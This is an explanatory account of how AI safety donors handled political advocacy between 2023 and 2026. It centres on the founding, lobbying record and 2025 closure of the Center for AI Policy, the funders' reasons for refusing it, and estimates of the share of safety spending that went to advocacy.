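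Some people in the community accepted a version of this objection. The forum post *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argued that the community sought power more than most advocacy groups do, because its members cared so much about results, felt that time was short and focused on elites. By this account, the community would naturally place advisers in government and fail to notice how this looked to outsiders.

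### How press coverage changed

In 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy wrote that journalists had at first treated groups linked to effective altruism as naive or as a corrupt project of billionaires with vested interests, but later portrayed them as heroes who looked out for the public. The employee gave the center and similar organisations some of the credit for this change.

A reviewer of the employee's draft suggested another cause, which the employee found fairly convincing. In 2023 the safety community had looked like the dominant force in AI policy, so it attracted hostile reporters. As it became clear that industry had more power, those reporters turned to the companies. The growth in lobbying and the industry's later spending on elections fit this explanation. Nobody seems to have measured the coverage, though, and both causes could have contributed.

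The change was also incomplete. The *Washington Examiner*, a conservative paper, was still investigating Open Philanthropy's network in April 2026. In 2023 critics had suspected safety groups of serving OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other safety nonprofits that had criticised it, because it suspected that rivals such as Elon Musk were behind them.

### What advocates changed

Some donors and advocates tried to remove the appearance of a conflict. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity, so he could no longer profit from it personally. But the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well, so critics can still say that the community's funding depends partly on a company it wants governments to regulate.

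Advocates also distanced themselves further from the companies. The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* drew attention to lobbying by OpenAI and others, though it still held that industry deserved a seat at the table. Another forum essay urged readers to stop calling the developers "labs" and treat them as corporations, arguing that investors would force any company at the frontier to maximise profit. It also warned that people who joined these companies to make AI safer could end up lobbying for them. The separation was never complete, since Karnofsky and others went to work at Anthropic.

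Finding other donors took longer. Horizon had always planned to have several donors, and by late 2023 it had support from two smaller family foundations. But that year it also received $11.8 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

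Newer groups sought other funding from the start. Matsakis reported that the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Daniel Colson, who had once helped run a project to start effective altruism groups at universities, was distancing himself from the movement after its largest scandal, the arrest of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried for fraud. Colson started his Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute with money from people in technology and finance. He did not name them, so outsiders could not check whether any owned shares in an AI company.

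## What funders did with the objections

Unlike most critics of campaigning, funders could refuse to pay for it. In 2025 five institutions supplied most of the money for AI safety: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures. An advocacy group that persuaded none of them had to find private donors or close.

### Why advocacy looked riskier than research

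Muehlhauser illustrated sign uncertainty with a $1 million grant that had a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the same grant also had a 30 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit would fall to 10 units, at $100,000 each. To be worth as much as the harmless grant, it would have to produce 175 units when it succeeded.

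Funders applied this kind of reasoning to research and advocacy. A research paper that nobody reads wastes some money and time, but a lobbying campaign that goes wrong can tie its cause to one party or get a bad law passed. That law might last, because Congress fully repeals less than one law per two-year term on average. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, had also warned that ideas are hard to take back once people have heard them. The first person to raise AI risk with a congressional office therefore has an especially large influence, good or bad.

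However, Muehlhauser also warned that badly targeted funding for alignment research could speed up AI more than it improved safety. Refusing an advocacy grant can do harm if the opportunity to legislate is gone before anyone has a law to propose. Funders who counted only the possible harm from lobbying would therefore have made research look safer than it was.

By April 2023 Muehlhauser was ready to name some policies. Lizka (2023) reposted his list on the Effective Altruism Forum as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*. He wanted the United States to license frontier models and large clusters of AI chips, require independent audits and reports of dangerous incidents, clarify when developers were liable for harm, and create ways to shut down large training runs quickly. He thought the country generally regulated too much, but that AI justified an exception.

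He warned that the opinions on the list were his own and not Open Philanthropy's, and that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny or was detailed enough to put into law immediately. Any of them, he cautioned, might do more harm than good. He wrote that the post should not convince anyone, but he invited people who could develop or promote the ideas to contact him. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares.

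One of his notes shows why he was so careful. A year earlier he had weakly supported subsidies for American chip factories, but newer analysis had led him to think they would probably do harm by speeding up AI. If he had paid lobbyists to win those subsidies, he would soon have regretted it.

The economist Tyler Cowen attacked the list despite its many caveats. He accepted some of the ideas but thought that building security features into chips would amount to mass surveillance of computers. He added that the proposal would "hurt the EA brand", meaning effective altruism's reputation. A funder could therefore draw criticism just for naming policies, before anyone had lobbied for them.

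### A group that would not wait

When the Center for AI Policy started that summer, its founding announcement contrasted it with organisations that developed ideas and built up influence to use later. The center planned to draft laws and lobby for them immediately, while lawmakers were interested, and to tell lawmakers openly that it feared extinction. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and it was already short of funds when it announced its launch.

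The center's model bill included several measures from Muehlhauser's list, so it is unlikely that Open Philanthropy later refused to fund the center simply because it disliked the policies. Muehlhauser had been speaking only for himself, however.

The center began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, according to Green-Lowe, who joined to work on legislation and later ran it. Much of that team left shortly after the center made its first professional hires. It had ten staff by January 2025 but averaged about six over its life. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and some 250 committees and subcommittees.

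The center held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, most of them in the second. It also ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers, and brought 14 university groups to the Capitol to demonstrate what AI could do. Green-Lowe put the cost to the movement at about $2 million. Even if all of that had gone to meetings, each would have cost about $4,900.

The results are harder to measure. Three congressional offices accepted changes the center proposed to their bills, such as stronger powers for a safety office, but none of the bills passed. The center was also the only listed endorser of a bill to spend $5 million on better checks of customers who order synthetic DNA. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressional candidate it had endorsed, later questioned AI companies about their security promises in language close to the center's. A former employee who reviewed this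 record in 2025 concluded that nobody really knew how much difference the center had made.

The center did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe reported that staffers who heard about a ban or pause on superintelligence research tended to stare blankly and end the meeting. Proposals for compulsory security audits got the center invited back to meet more senior staff. Green-Lowe also wanted the government to know who owned advanced chips, so that it could impose a pause later if it chose to.

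Green-Lowe thought the safety community had wasted the policy window of spring 2023 because it had neither a concrete proposal nor a network of lobbyists to promote one. He wanted both to be ready before the next crisis. His own organisation published its bill nearly eleven months after Altman's Senate hearing, which shows how long such preparation can take. He did not promise that Congress would act in any particular year, so it was hard to judge after two years whether the organisation was a good investment.

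### How the money ran out

Green-Lowe wrote that donors in 2024 sometimes sent six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Finding a new employee took him about 80 hours, while raising the money for a year of that person's salary took about one, and he made hiring decisions on that basis. In 2025 funding fell by more than half, and several institutions and individuals turned him down. By May the center had about $150,000 left and needed about $133,000 a month to keep its staff, and it closed in June.

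Green-Lowe later published some of the refusals. Open Philanthropy wrote that it thought highly of the center's work on policy ideas and that the center's lobbying record was better than it had first believed. But it had doubts about the center's "political aptitudes" and did not think the center had achieved enough that would not have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy said the center therefore fell short of its "especially high bar" for lobbying groups. It added that such groups had trouble finding donors because of "heightened sensitivities" and their less favourable tax status.

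The tax problem was separate from the concern that lobbying might backfire. American charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying. A group that wants to do more can register under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, as the center did, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. Many foundations and charitable accounts cannot give to such groups or find it complicated. The former employee roughly estimated that these restrictions affected 38 percent of American charitable giving.

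The "sensitivities" may have included the press reports that had traced Washington's AI advisers to their donors. Someone who worked in government relations suggested this in a comment on Green-Lowe's appeal for money, but did not know whether the coverage had influenced any funder.

Other funders gave different reasons for refusing. Longview said the center was doing good work but that it knew of more promising projects than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the center was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that deliberately wipes out humanity, and that it would trade honesty for influence. This was nearly the opposite of the fear that frank talk about extinction would discredit the cause. Green-Lowe pointed to three articles in which the center had openly discussed the danger, but the manager did not directly respond to them.

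### Green-Lowe's case against the funders

Green-Lowe blamed the way the funders made decisions. In a seven-post series from 2025, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that they were paying for far too much research and far too little political work. He counted the people working on American AI governance and found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

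He based the count on job titles and public profiles, and divided some people's time between the two categories. He left out his own ten staff because they were about to lose their jobs. Including them would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1 researchers per advocate. He also left out British researchers whose work might be useful in Washington, and including them would have raised the ratio. Because many researchers also brief officials, he recalculated on the assumption that each spent a tenth of the working week on advocacy, at half a professional's effectiveness, and still found nearly three researchers for every advocate.

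He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site to explain why the balance mattered. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but a site with one carpenter and five surveyors will produce very few houses. He also described the value of the community's AI governance work as *Q* × *P*, where *Q* is the quality of its ideas and *P* is the power of its advocacy. If nobody promotes the ideas, *P* is close to zero and so is the value.

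If *Q* rises in proportion to the number of researchers and *P* in proportion to the number of advocates, Green-Lowe's figures give a product of 202.5 × 55.75 ≈ 11,300. Dividing the same people equally would give 129.1 × 129.1 ≈ 16,700, which is 48 percent more. Moving people into advocacy therefore raises the product only until the two groups are equal, whereas Green-Lowe wanted advocates to outnumber researchers.

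The funders worried that the ideas might be harmful, which would make *Q* negative in the formula and mean that more advocacy made the result worse. Green-Lowe thought researchers had already identified at least some harmless ways to make progress. Muehlhauser had warned that any of his twelve ideas might do harm, so a funder who shared his doubts would want more research before paying for more lobbying.

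Green-Lowe also thought that funders favoured researchers because most funders had been researchers themselves. In the public profiles of the five institutions' staff, he found one clear expert in political advocacy, five possible experts and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each possible expert as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 percent of one, for a total of five experts, compared with 19 researchers counted on a similar basis.

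Funders also consulted people in Washington. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the center that they were not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. If those people advised against the center, the funder's lack of political experience can't fully explain the decision. Green-Lowe suspected that many such consultants were too junior to judge, and that funders gave too much weight to friends' opinions.

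His most practical complaint was that he never knew what he had to achieve. Before joining the center, he had helped counties award grants for homelessness services. Judges scored each programme against written criteria, awarding up to eight points for supplying the promised number of flats and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. AI safety funders gave him no such criteria. He asked how many bills Open Philanthropy had expected the center to improve for $2 million, or how many meetings it had wanted.

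One funder replied that advocates would chase any published target, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with minor staffers. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could score the quality of meetings as well. This seems reasonable, and with written criteria he would at least have learned sooner that he was falling short. But the criteria would not have shown whether the meetings made a catastrophe less likely, and he admitted that people working on AI governance get very little feedback on this until it is too late.

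A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A group that cost $2 million and cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms, at $20,000 each. When Green-Lowe asked about the idea again in 2025, the manager by then thought such estimates were too difficult and said funders mostly had to rely on judgment. Green-Lowe still thought rough numbers would be better than none.

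### A former employee's account

The former employee at first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. Several people who knew the funders then told the employee that the center's own faults had mattered more, and the employee largely came to agree.

The worst mistake was probably hiring too quickly. Some employees were poorly suited to their jobs, and the center lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. A team member who left had become less hopeful about getting major laws through Congress, was not excited about the team, and did not feel suited to advocacy. The employee thought any funder could reasonably hold these departures against the center, but was less critical of its growth in 2024, because few people could have predicted that such eager donors would lose interest within a year.

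The employee still thought funders asked too much of lobbying groups, because they seemed to expect outstanding leaders and staff with long experience in AI safety or on Capitol Hill. Such people were hard to find in a young field with few junior jobs where newcomers could gain experience. A research group could presumably start with a less qualified team, because its mistakes would be less public.

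Funders feared that a clumsy, weaker group would polarise the issue and use up time that lawmakers might have given to a better one. The second worry looks serious given Green-Lowe's estimate that an average staffer could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, all of which a single meeting could use. The employee replied that a good event can increase a politician's interest. Senator Blumenthal, for example, had spoken at the center's demonstration day and later attended other events on AI safety.

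The center built relationships with offices in both parties to reduce the risk of polarisation. The employee thought AI was entering politics anyway, so advocacy should be compared with a debate that safety advocates had stayed out of. They also suggested that people who feared a permanent bad law could ask for an expiry date in the bill instead of opposing all lobbying.

While preparing the account, the employee talked to several people about the center's record, and none argued that it had done more harm than good. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because people may hesitate to tell a former employee that the center was harmful, and damage to relations with lawmakers might take years to appear. Still, critics of advocacy had warned of active harm, while most complaints about the center were that it had achieved too little.

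### How much money went to advocacy

The employee also tried to estimate what share of its spending the field put into direct advocacy. Based on public grant records, it appeared to be less than 2 percent, but funders do not report every grant, and some funders are especially likely to omit political grants. The employee was 90 percent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 percent. Someone familiar with the field's finances narrowed the range to between 1 and 10 percent and gave 2.5 percent as a best guess.

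The employee was also unsure of the total, and thought the whole AI safety field spent between $400 million and $2 billion a year, with $800 million as a best guess. The central estimate for direct advocacy is therefore 2.5% of $800 million, or $20 million a year. The lowest figures give 1% of $400 million, or $4 million, and the highest give 15% of $2 billion, or $300 million, which is 75 times as much.

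Green-Lowe's count of advocates provides a rough check on the central estimate. The center's minimum budget was $1.6 million for ten people, or $160,000 each. At that rate, the 55.75 advocates he counted would cost about $8.9 million a year. This is less than half the central estimate, but it covers only the United States, and some groups pay more than the center did. Both figures suggest that advocacy received a small part of the field's money.

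A small share does not by itself prove that funders were biased against advocacy, since the $800 million also pays for technical research, which needs expensive staff and computers. The choices of individual funders say more. The employee found the following in public records in 2025:

| Funder | Grants to groups set up to lobby |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation; no others listed |
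| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several, including the Center for AI Policy, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm |
| Future of Life Institute | Runs its own lobbying arm; had recently funded Encode |
| Founders Pledge | None; its AI recommendations leave such groups out |
| Long-Term Future Fund | None found |
| Longview | None listed, though it seems to keep most of its grants private |

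The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the most willing to take the risk. Jaan Tallinn, one of its main donors, funded efforts to restrain the AI industry even though he was an early investor in Anthropic. But by May 2025, according to Green-Lowe, the fund had announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups, which made the center's last months harder.

Americans for Responsible Innovation is an example of a group that could satisfy a cautious funder. It aimed to advise Washington on every part of AI policy, so it worked on present harms as well as catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. It had experienced policy staff, its own researchers and the largest team in the field. Politicians who doubted the risk of extinction could still find it useful, whereas the center focused mainly on catastrophic risk.

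### How far the objections prevailed

The closure was only a partial victory for the people who opposed campaigning. They had made most of their objections in 2023, yet donors gave to the center eagerly in 2024 and stopped in 2025, so something else must have changed. The center's early staff had left, stronger competitors had appeared, and the Trump administration had taken office. Funders may also have had time to notice that the center's bill had no sponsor.

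Other advocacy groups continued to raise money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the center's closure in June 2025, the same week that another advocacy organisation, the Alliance for Secure AI, launched. If funders had wanted to keep the whole community out of politics, fewer groups would probably have been growing. In its letter, Open Philanthropy gave the strength of the field as one reason for turning the center down.

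The fear of backfire had more influence on the standard that funders set. Open Philanthropy openly held lobbying groups to a higher standard, which the former employee attributed largely to concern about harm. A research group with the same turnover and uncertain results might have survived, but nobody can test this because the funders published no comparable scores.

The refusals also affected which demands reached Congress. With the closure, Washington lost a group that combined openness about extinction with a detailed licensing bill. The former employee knew of no other advocacy group still drafting a broad law to control the most dangerous AI, and regretted this more than almost anything else about the closure. PauseAI's American branch continued to lobby frankly about extinction. It campaigned for a treaty against superintelligence and had held more than 100 meetings with federal and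 state policymakers.

### Grants after the closure

AI safety funders soon had much more money to give. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and would soon direct more than $1 billion. If direct advocacy still received 2.5 percent, it would get $25 million of that $1 billion, enough for about fifteen groups with budgets like the center's. No comparable estimate of advocacy's share seems to exist for 2026, and that share would not include money for election campaigns.

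By February 2026, opinion in the community had moved towards political work. In a survey that month at a meeting of AI safety leaders, respondents named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a guide for people choosing careers, describes policy advocacy as "particularly important". The survey does not show whether funders changed their grants.

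The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, argued in July 2026 that funders had not changed enough. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he wrote that governments and companies were ignoring safety measures that researchers already understood. He wanted at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. He acknowledged that his own organisation would benefit from such a shift. He also acknowledged that funders might have had good reasons for refusing to fund the Center for AI Policy, though its strategy had looked sound to him.

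He rejected the argument that advocacy could backfire, saying that AI policy was already partisan and the existing rules were already flawed. He was too quick to give the first reason, because most supporters of both American parties still wanted stricter rules in the autumn of 2026, and a careless campaign could have lost some of them. His argument that waiting also carries a risk is stronger, especially for someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years.

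He also disputed that a second group talking to the same officials is a waste of money. Senior colleagues had often told him that an institution was "already covered", but he sometimes found that one person had given one talk there in 2023. He cited a study of doorstep campaigning in which ten-minute personal conversations changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If a good conversation achieves so little, officials probably need to hear about a danger several times, from people who do not work together. A funder who pays only for the best group on each subject would miss the benefit of this repetition.

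Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, moved partway toward supporting advocacy. In 2025 it showed interest in an organisation that would train advocates, which would help with the shortage of experienced people that made its own standard so hard to meet. In 2026 Asya Bergal, who works there, argued that many people joining research organisations would do more good by building up the field, for example by founding or joining groups that train newcomers. The head of CeSIA thought the same reasoning applied to advocacy and wanted to add it to Bergal's list.
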